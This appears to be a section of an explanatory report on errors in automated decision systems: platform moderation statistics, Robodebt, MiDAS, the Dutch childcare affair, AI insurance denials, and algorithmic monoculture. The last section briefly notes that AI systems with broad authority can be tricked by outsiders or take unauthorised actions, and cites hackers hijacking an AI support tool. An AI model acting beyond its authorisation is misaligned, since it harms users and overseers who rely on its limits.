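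Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, has tried to count the cases, but press reports of its figures conflict. Some articles say it recorded 657 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first six months of 2026. Infobae, relying on Tech Times' description of the group's report, gives 657 incidents across all platforms in 44 countries, with 514 of them (78 per cent) on Meta's. A subheading in the same article, however, assigns all 657 to Meta. The figure of 514 is probably right, because it comes from a breakdown of the total, which a hurried writer could easily mistake for Meta's share.

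The group had counted 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in all of 2025, so 514 in half a year suggests that the rate rose almost fivefold. But the two counts may not cover the same things. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the 210 were account removals and severe restrictions affecting groups concerned with gender, health and justice, up from 81 the year before. If the 2026 count covered a wider range of users, that would explain part of the rise. News coverage of the group may also have led more people to report incidents to it. Meta denied that censorship was escalating.

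Even a consistent count could not show what caused the incidents. An account may disappear because a model or a human reviewer misread a post, because opponents reported it in large numbers, or because its owner broke a rule. Meta's bug might explain some of the wave of removals that campaigners noticed from October 2025, since both occurred in the same quarter, but nobody has shown a link.

The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh and a researcher at Utrecht University examined 3,520 cases that users had submitted between 2021 and 2025, including suspensions, removed posts and reduced reach, according to *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026). Only 32.5 per cent involved an identifiable violation of policy. People who think they deserved a penalty rarely report it to a campaign group, so this does not mean that two thirds of Meta's decisions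 about Palestinian content were wrong.

Where Meta gave a reason for those restrictions, 57.2 per cent came under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. Among journalists, the share was 71.1 per cent. The policy is meant to stop support for terrorist groups, but journalists covering a war have to name and show such groups, so their work can look like the material the policy bans, just as the post about the man's cousin did.

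### Languages, dialects and models

The employees' complaint about languages other than English is hard to check against Meta's global averages, because a high error rate in one language may barely change them. Suppose 5 per cent of all removals are in a language where precision is only 60 per cent, meaning that four in ten removals are wrong. If precision everywhere else is 92.6 per cent, the global figure is still 91 per cent.

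The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* points out that models that handle a language poorly leave up local insults they fail to recognize and take down friendly expressions they misclassify as insults. The Board wants companies to keep testing their systems on the users most at risk, since good results for the majority may hide bad ones for a minority.

Precision can differ between languages even if a model understands them equally well. The improved classifier from the first example has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.024 per cent. Its precision is 95 per cent in a language where 0.5 per cent of posts break the rules, but about 79 per cent in one where only 0.1 per cent of posts do. A lawful post is equally likely to be removed in either language, but the share of removals that are wrong is about four times as high in the second.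 A fair comparison therefore needs the false positive rate and recall for each language as well as the precision.

Accuracy can also vary between dialects of the same language. A platform that tests its system on "Arabic" may have tested it mainly on formal written Arabic or one country's dialect, while its users write in many dialects. Meta has said it is working on this by improving the accuracy of its Arabic moderation and sending posts to reviewers who know the relevant dialect.

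Two models with the same error rate can disagree about which posts break the rules. If each misjudges 100 of the same 1,000 posts, they disagree on none when they misjudge the same posts and on 200 when their mistakes don't overlap. In the second case, a switch such as Meta's from Gemini to Muse Spark could leave the overall error rate unchanged but wrongly remove posts by people who had never had trouble before.

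To detect these differences, a company would have to run each model on the same posts, have native speakers of each dialect label them, and publish wrongful removals and missed violations separately. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls for regular audits of companies based on actual performance and for independent oversight, whether people or AI make the decisions.

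### What "accuracy" means in European reports

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this wording is too vague to produce useful reports. It does not specify which posts a platform should test, whose judgement counts as correct, or which measure to use, so each company can choose the options that make it look best.

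A program that removed nothing would score higher on overall accuracy than the classifier in the opening example, so Wei and colleagues propose precision and recall instead. They also give a legal reason, which is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination. Each false positive interferes with someone's freedom of expression, and each missed piece of illegal hate speech leaves discriminatory content online. Reporting both measures shows how a platform has balanced the two rights.

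A combined score would hide the balance between precision and recall. The F1 score, a common way of merging the two, is 64 per cent both for a system with 90 per cent precision and 50 per cent recall and for a system with those figures reversed, although the second system removes far more lawful speech.

The public database of platforms' decisions cannot be used to measure how often they are wrong, because it records the decisions but not whether they were right. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion of its entries from the eight months around the 2024 European elections. They found no meaningful change in enforcement around the vote, but could not tell whether the platforms had made no adjustments or the database's structure had hidden them.

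### Estimating what a system misses

Recall is much harder to estimate than precision. A platform can estimate precision by checking a sample of the posts it removed. To estimate recall, it also has to estimate how many violations are still online, which is hard because they are scattered among an enormous number of lawful posts.

In the opening example, 50,000 violations remain among 98.6 million posts, or about 1 in 2,000. If people checked 10,000 of those posts at random, they would find about 5 violations on average, but could find 2 or 9 by chance. The platform would then estimate its recall at 96 or 84 per cent, when the true figure is 90. Checking enough posts to narrow that range would be expensive, and Wei and colleagues note that EU law also protects companies from disproportionate burdens.

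The proposed solution is stratified sampling. The platform uses a classifier to sort the remaining posts into groups by score and checks a sample from each group. It then multiplies the share of violations in each sample by the size of the group to estimate how many violations the group contains. This lets the platform do most of its checking in the groups where violations are likely.

Suppose 1 million of the remaining posts have fairly high scores and 4 per cent of them are violations, while only 0.01 per cent of the other 97.6 million are. People check 5,000 posts from each group. In the high-scoring group they find about 200 violations, which gives a fairly firm estimate of 40,000 for the whole group. In the low-scoring group they will probably find one or none. The resulting estimate of recall would usually fall between about 87 and 93 per cent, a range half as wide as before with the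 same number of checks, 10,000.

This works even with a bad classifier. More violations end up in the low-scoring group, which widens the range, but the estimate is still correct on average as long as people sample every group. Wei and colleagues found in simulations that the method estimated recall efficiently, and they applied it to part of Reddit. There, they found several defensible ways to report recall, because the DSA doesn't specify what the figure should cover.

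### What reversed decisions can prove

Platforms' reversals of their own decisions are another source of evidence. Agarwal and colleagues show that these reversals can set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If a platform removes a post, then reviews the same evidence under the same rule and restores it, the removal was a mistake by the platform's own standard. There must be at least as many wrongful removals as reversals of this kind, no matter who appealed. Reversals are a poor basis for estimating the error rate itself, because most people never appeal and those who do are not typical.

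They illustrate this with a platform that removes 1 million posts and promises that no more than 3 per cent of its removals will be wrong. It later reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7 per cent. This shows, without anyone checking a sample, that the platform broke its promise, unless more than 36 per cent of the reversals were acts of goodwill or rested on new evidence. Similarly, posts that a platform first left up and then removed after a user's report give a minimum for missed violations.

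Reversals on appeal give only a minimum for a platform's error rate. If users appealed against 5 per cent of removals and won half the time, the platform would have admitted that 2.5 per cent of its removals were wrong, but the true rate could be 3 per cent or 30. A platform also cannot simply divide this month's reversals by this month's removals, because some of those reversals may be of earlier removals.

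If an audit of the same million removals had found that at most 30,000 were wrong, the 47,000 reversals would show that the audit or the records were faulty. The reversals alone would not show that the moderation was bad. Outsiders can rarely apply the main test, which compares reversals with the platform's target, because the DSA does not require platforms to declare a target in advance.

The European Commission's February 2026 figure of 50 million reversed decisions is a minimum number of mistakes only to the extent that platforms reversed the decisions because they were wrong. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of decisions, since 50 million is 5 per cent of 1 billion but 0.5 per cent of 10 billion. The figure leaves out everyone who did not complain, and a higher total next year could mean either more mistakes or more users who know they can appeal.

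Appeals Centre Europe is an outside body that settles disputes between users and platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers cases handled between April 2025 and March 2026, it disagreed with the platform in about 65 per cent of the cases where the platform had removed content under its rules on restricted goods and services. Users thought these disputes were worth pursuing, so the rate of disagreement for all such removals would probably be much lower. The body could seldom judge account suspensions, because in the vast majority of cases the platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content it needed.

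## What happened when automated systems decided about benefits, health care and liberty?

The evidence on automated welfare systems is much better than the evidence on speech. When a government wrongly accuses thousands of people, a royal commission, a parliament or an auditor can demand its records, and platforms rarely face similar demands. Some of the fullest records come from Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, while the Dutch system learned from data.

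### Robodebt

From July 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used a program to look for people who had been overpaid benefits since the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the official inquiry.

A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only an annual total. The program spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

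Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and draws benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings in those 13 fortnights. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those when she had no work. If her benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the program calculates that she was overpaid A$425 a fortnight. It therefore calculates a debt of A$5,525 for the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

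Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for the royal commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that it fails for many people who don't work standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He warned about the practice in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

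The department asked people to explain the difference between the two figures. If someone could not, or never saw the letter, the department could calculate a debt from the average. To disprove the debt, the woman in the example would need payslips that might be several years old, perhaps from an employer that had since closed.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 per person. Some of them may have owed money, but averaging their income could not show that they did. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

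The scheme survived heavy public criticism at the end of 2016. It also survived numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice*. In November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income and conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action in 2020 and cut every debt that involved averaging to zero. The commission's final report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

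### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan had already made much the same mistake. From October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. If a worker had earned wages in part of a quarter and claimed benefits in the rest, the agency could average the wages over the whole quarter, which made it look as if the worker had been employed while claiming to be unemployed.

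MiDAS could both flag suspicious claims and make the finding of fraud. Its designers intended it to run without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency’s alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people who were fined tens of thousands of dollars.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them found 93 per cent of those it checked to be wrong. Julia Dale, the agency's director, repeated that error rate in a letter (Dale 2023), and it has become the best-known fact about MiDAS. The error rate was much lower in a later review, in which staff had re-examined 14,454 cases by May 2017 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency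 making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff had apparently played some part in many of the original determinations covered by the later review, which may explain much of the difference.

Averaged wages were the reason for 72 per cent of the reversals, or about 4,900 cases. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied a week-by-week record of wages. Some people whose findings were reversed may therefore have committed fraud. The 47.5 per cent is best understood as the share of accusations that the agency couldn't support once it had to produce proof.

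Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases in August 2015, a month after Australia's Robodebt scheme began. Two years later, the Michigan agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to contain inaccuracies. Officials then examined the claims with the highest scores and, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, hastily marked some of them as fraudulent. The model systematically gave high scores to certain claims by parents with dual nationality.

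A model of this kind can learn from the authority's own habits in choosing which claims to check. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and 5 per cent of the claims in each group contain mistakes. Officials distrust one group and check 400 of its claims, finding 20 mistakes, but check only 100 claims from the other group and find 5. If the model learns from the number of mistakes found in each group, it will treat the distrusted group as four times as risky and send officials back to it. A developer could avoid this by comparing the share of checked claims that contained mistakes, which is 5 per cent in both groups. Amnesty International describes a similar loop in the Dutch system, which flagged people without Dutch nationality more often and adapted over time without meaningful human oversight.

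Tens of thousands of families suffered, and one common estimate is that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 parents as deliberate frauds. The model's error rate can't be worked out from that number, because officials also chose targets in other ways and decided what to do with them. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her allowance back to 2008. The bill was more than €100,000, and according to Politico the ordeal took nine years of her life. Most accounts say the model was introduced in 2013, so it probably had nothing to do with her first letter.

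A 2024 parliamentary inquiry gave a broader explanation, finding that public services had shifted from helping people to hunting for fraud, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). Budget cuts and digitisation left less help for people who struggled with forms, and tougher laws led officials to punish innocent mistakes. Even a perfectly fair model would have exposed families to this treatment, though it would have spread the harm more evenly.

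The authority used the model for about six years. The affair brought down the Dutch government in 2021, but the country's data protection watchdog later warned that "very little has changed". DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports the watchdog's finding that agencies still widely used poorly thought-out, discriminatory algorithms.

### Why the errors lasted

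All three systems shifted the burden of proof to the people accused. A program could produce an accusation with almost no effort from data the government already held, but disproving it took documents that only an employer or a childcare provider might have. In Michigan, the agency itself often struggled to get weekly wage records from employers during its review. Unemployed workers presumably found it even harder to get them from a former boss.

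Michigan's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations against them, so they could not appeal in time. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), which summarises the audits, reports that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of the appeals that people did bring. Because the agency counted unanswered letters as admissions, it could have mistaken people's silence for evidence that its system worked.

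Few people inside each organisation could both see the mistake and end it. An Australian tribunal member could cancel an individual debt but had no power over the program that issued the debts. Dutch officials who reviewed flagged families had the authority to clear them, but Amnesty found that these officials received no information about why the model had given a high score. In the cases that MiDAS handled alone, no employee studied the evidence before the accusation went out.

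Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the schemes, and their ignorance was not always accidental. The Australian commission found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been" in whether Robodebt was legal. Savings from recovered debts appear in a budget long before anyone adds up the wrongful debts, so a senior official can have good reasons not to ask. The same would be true if clerks made the decisions, but clerks who handle hundreds of cases have some chance of noticing that students keep getting debts they don't owe. An automated system removes many of those chances.

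### Insurers and the length of a hospital stay

US courts are now considering similar questions about who really decides. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and people with disabilities. Many members choose Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the coverage. The largest lawsuit over AI in these plans concerns nH Predict, a tool belonging to UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth.

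Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the algorithm nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

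An estimate like that could help a hospital plan its beds, but it becomes much more powerful when a company requires its staff to meet it. Internal documents showed that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and employees who missed it risked discipline. Long stays could have offset short ones if the target applied to an average over many patients. But if it applied to each patient, then regardless of the doctor's opinion, employees had about five hours of leeway on a projected stay of 20 days.

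UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It promised in its documents for members that clinical staff and physicians would decide, and the patients' surviving claims are that it broke this contract. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over records on how nH Predict works, whether it was designed to replace doctors' judgement, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. The company doesn't have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the patients' case but doesn't show whether the tool or other changes that came with it caused the increase.

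The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that 90 per cent of the nH Predict denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Posts on social media give the 90 per cent figure as the tool's overall error rate. If both of the complaint's figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 denials would not be tested on appeal. According to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025), the patients also accuse the company of approving any appeal that reaches a late stage, so that nobody completes the process and becomes able to sue.

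No court has yet decided what nH Predict did. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In a *Scheduling Order* of September 2026, she extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for the others, so the trial may come later. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool. Both sides in that case wanted another 16 weeks before the next deadlines, according to the July 2026 *Scheduling Order*.

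At Cigna, by contrast, doctors did sign the denials. Over two months, they rejected more than 300,000 payment requests through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica's reporting as summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. At that speed, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. Cigna calls the reporting misleading and denies in its court filing (Cigna, 2025) that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one matters less than whether a doctor could have read anything in 1.2 seconds. On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

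Congress is also considering prior authorisation more broadly, in which a patient needs the insurer's approval before treatment. On 2 December 2026, the House passed a bill that would make Medicare Advantage plans more open about how they use it, according to News India Times' *House Passes Rep. Ami Bera-Led Bipartisan Legislation* (2026). The Senate still has to pass the bill.

### Medicare's own trial

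Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026. It then began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), a six-year trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies use AI to help review requests for services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud.

The government had reason to worry about these services. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites research showing that average spending per use of skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. These products made up 83 per cent of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on the selected services.

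How the companies are paid is harder to defend. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that they receive a share of the savings from denied claims, though the government says it will penalise inappropriate decisions and high appeal rates. If a company's share were 10 per cent, denying one $21,200 claim would earn it $2,120. Penalties for wrongful denials have to outweigh such gains, and they depend partly on patients appealing.

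Under the rules, a licensed clinician must recommend any refusal to pay. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals. Even so, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that officials estimated only 62 per cent of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt. Software that approves easy cases also determines which patients must wait for a person to review their requests, and the wait burdens them. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get a back injection that used to take one trip.

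HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises the first evidence on results, a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the trial began. In its first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent relative to earlier levels. The data cannot show whether patients lost useless treatments or ones they needed, or how much of the fall was due to AI rather than the approval requirement itself, since some doctors will stop requesting a treatment if it means more paperwork.

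Medicare's managers learned of problems much sooner than Robodebt's critics got action. Within three months, the managers had demanded information or corrective plans from at least four of the six companies over delays, technical failures and poor communication, according to records described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

The trial was still running in late 2026. A House committee voted in June to cut off its funding (National Law Review, *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?*, 2026), but Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end it in July (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026). Democrats will control the Senate in the next Congress, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), which makes another attempt more likely.

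### Visas and social media posts

People can also lose the right to stay in a country because of a mistaken judgement about their speech. In March 2025, senior US officials told Axios that the State Department was launching "Catch and Revoke", an effort to cancel the visas of foreign nationals who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. The Axios report, quoted in FlowingData's *AI system to revoke student visas* (2025), describes AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders.

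The report establishes what officials planned, but not which model they used, how accurate it was, or how many students lost visas because of it. The scale alone is a reason for concern because, as with rare violations on a platform, most flags could be wrong. If 50 of 50,000 students were real supporters of a terrorist group, and a system caught 90 per cent of them but also flagged 1 per cent of the other students, only about one in twelve flagged students would be a real supporter.

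The criterion is also vaguer than any used in Robodebt. A program can at least compare a claimant's reported wages with an employer's records, but no record can settle whether a student "appears to support" a group. A student who condemns a war, quotes a spokesman or shares a news photograph may look like a supporter, just as the man who posted about his cousin looked like a recruiter. If an official treats the flag as evidence, the student has to prove what a post meant, perhaps in a second language and years after writing it.

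### The case for prediction: bail

Human officials also take away people's liberty by mistake, and sometimes a model could do better. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether the person will come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases to make that prediction. The model used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

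The data had a gap, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers got around this by comparing judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose that out of 100 defendants each, a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict one releases 80. The model is used to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The outcomes for the remaining 80 are known, since the lenient judge released them all. If 9 of them miss court, compared with 12 of the 80 whom the strict judge released, the model's selection was better than the strict judge's.

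In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the model could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in missed appearances. They also found that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. Anyone who wants to leave bail entirely to judges therefore has to justify jailing many people who might safely have been released.

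The largest figures depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. But judges may have jailed some defendants for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The simulation also applied the model's choices directly, while a real judge may ignore its advice or follow it only for some defendants. Experiments on human reviewers have examined this problem. Judges may also have aims other than court attendance, such as protecting a frightened witness.

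Bail suits this kind of test unusually well because courts record whether released defendants appear. Benefit fraud has no such independent record when the only evidence is the agency's own finding. But a defendant wrongly jailed because of a model's prediction is worse off than a Robodebt claimant in one respect, because she has no document, like the claimant's payslips, to prove that she would have come to court.

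## How could broad authority for AI systems endanger many people at once?

Australia's Robodebt scheme issued unlawful debts to more than 400,000 people because it applied the same faulty calculation to all of them. An AI system with broad authority over speech, accounts or public services can spread a mistake just as widely. Whoever controls its instructions can also misuse it, outsiders can trick it, and it may take actions that nobody authorised. If it replaces enough staff, there may be nobody left to refuse a bad order or take over its work.

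Some of these dangers are better documented than others. Hackers have already used an AI support tool to take over thousands of accounts, and researchers report that China's ruling party uses LLMs for censorship. The fear that nobody will be left to refuse orders is based mostly on argument rather than on documented cases.

### The same mistake everywhere

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term is an analogy to farming, where a disease can destroy a whole field if every plant in it is the same variety.

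Suppose five platforms each wrongly ban 1 in 100 of their law-abiding users. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that a particular law-abiding person loses all five accounts is 1 in 10 billion. If all five use the same model, and it makes the same decision about a person each time, the chance is 1 in 100. Among a million law-abiding people with accounts on all five platforms, the shared model would ban about 10,000 from all of them, while unrelated mistakes at the same error rate would almost certainly ban nobody from all five.

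Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrary algorithms are morally troubling because they can shut the same people out of many opportunities. If one employer rejects an applicant for an arbitrary reason, the applicant can try another. If most employers use the same system, they will all reject the applicant for the same reason, and losing that many opportunities is a serious harm that needs a justification. The system could pass the usual tests for discrimination and still cause this harm, because the people it misjudges may not share a legally protected trait. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to decisions so that the same people don't lose every time.

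A single company that runs several services can also shut someone out of all of them. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that Meta banned the technology writer M.G. Siegler three times and that Siegler suddenly lost access to WhatsApp without explanation. Many Europeans arrange their work and childcare through WhatsApp, so a ban there deprives them of much more than a place to post.

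Monoculture can make decisions worse on average even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using a model in which two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm both can use, then hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

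Suppose only one of three candidates is good. A recruiter has a two-in-three chance of ranking that candidate first, and the algorithm has a three-in-four chance. When either gets it wrong, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or last. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 46% | 43% |
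| Firm uses the algorithm | 51% | 44% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 44 per cent chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 46 per cent if both had kept their recruiters, and the chance that either firm hires that candidate falls from 92 to 88 per cent. If the algorithm ranks the candidate last, both firms miss them, whereas a second recruiter judges afresh and may correct the first one's mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, however good the firms' recruiters are, there is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though both would do better if they kept their recruiters.

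The loss has a limit, however. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extended the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that when each firm chooses what is best for itself, the firms together still get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. The bound follows from considering the candidates each firm would hire in that best arrangement. If rivals have already hired candidates worth at least half of the total, that value still counts toward what the firms get together. Otherwise, more than half is still available, and the firms could get it by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, they must be doing at least that well.

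This proof assumes that, for any two candidates, a ranking is more likely to put them in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens if the advice is systematically biased, and it disappears if the bias can be arbitrarily large. A model that regularly mistakes one dialect's friendly expressions for insults, for example, is systematically biased.

The hiring model applies only loosely to speech, because one platform keeping a post doesn't stop another from keeping it too. But a fresh look is valuable in both cases. An appeal is most useful when the second judge doesn't share the first one's blind spots, so a platform gains little by having the same AI model check its own decision.

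Using a second model from another company may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

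Kim and colleagues had LLMs rank real résumés in a simulated job market, where each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using an LLM chosen at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable. When each firm could hire only one person, successful applicants got jobs they preferred if the firms shared an LLM, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose.

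The evidence on whether AI models make the same moderation decisions is mixed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.82 between Google's Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 on one set of posts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both models come from the same company, but Gemini also agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on most posts. This agreement includes shared correct decisions as well as shared mistakes. However, the paper also reports that, under the policy of the social network Bluesky, a safety model called Shieldstral flagged 34 per cent of a random sample of posts, while Meta's Llama 4 flagged less than 7 per cent.

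A more basic objection is that models may fail together because some questions are hard. Two students who both miss the hardest exam question haven't necessarily copied from each other. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan allowed for the difficulty of each question in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), much of the apparent monoculture disappeared, and some pairs of models even seemed to agree slightly less than expected. Raghavan helped start this line of research in 2021, and Garg was one of the researchers behind the 60 per cent figure, so neither has an obvious wish to dismiss the problem.

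But Jo and colleagues also found a problem with their correction for question difficulty, which they had to estimate from how many models got each question wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the correction hides the blind spot. The errors of OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when Jo and colleagues compared those models only with each other, but a correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. For the full set, they could not tell whether the models shared errors because the questions were hard or because the models had a common blind spot.

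The remedy depends on why the models fail together, though the harm to someone banned from five platforms is the same either way. If the models learned from similar data, platforms could reduce the danger by using models with different training. If the posts are hard to judge, another model will probably fail too, and the platform needs more context or a person who understands the situation.

### Control by whoever writes the instructions

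An employee who adds a phrase to a moderation prompt can change the verdict on every post that fits it, whether the phrase is "or to warn others" or "or insults the president". A company with human moderators has to explain a rule against insulting the president to thousands of people, some of whom may object, apply it half-heartedly or send it to a journalist. With an LLM, a handful of employees could introduce the rule in an afternoon. If the system only reduces the reach of the affected posts, the people who wrote them may never find out.

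A government could use this power without ordering platforms to remove specific posts. Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025) summarises a discussion among members of the initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. It warns that governments could give platforms standards or expectations that the companies then build into their systems. A removal order identifies the content at issue and leaves a record that someone can challenge in court. But once a company turns an official's expectation into a line of a prompt or a set of training examples, an outsider would struggle to trace it to the government.

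Participants also worried that companies might offer or withhold moderation features to avoid penalties or influence regulation. Even without a secret deal, a law that requires a platform to reduce harmful content can make removing too much the safer choice for the company if regulators mainly enforce that part of the law. These are the participants' concerns about what could happen, and the summary doesn't document a case in which a government changed a prompt.

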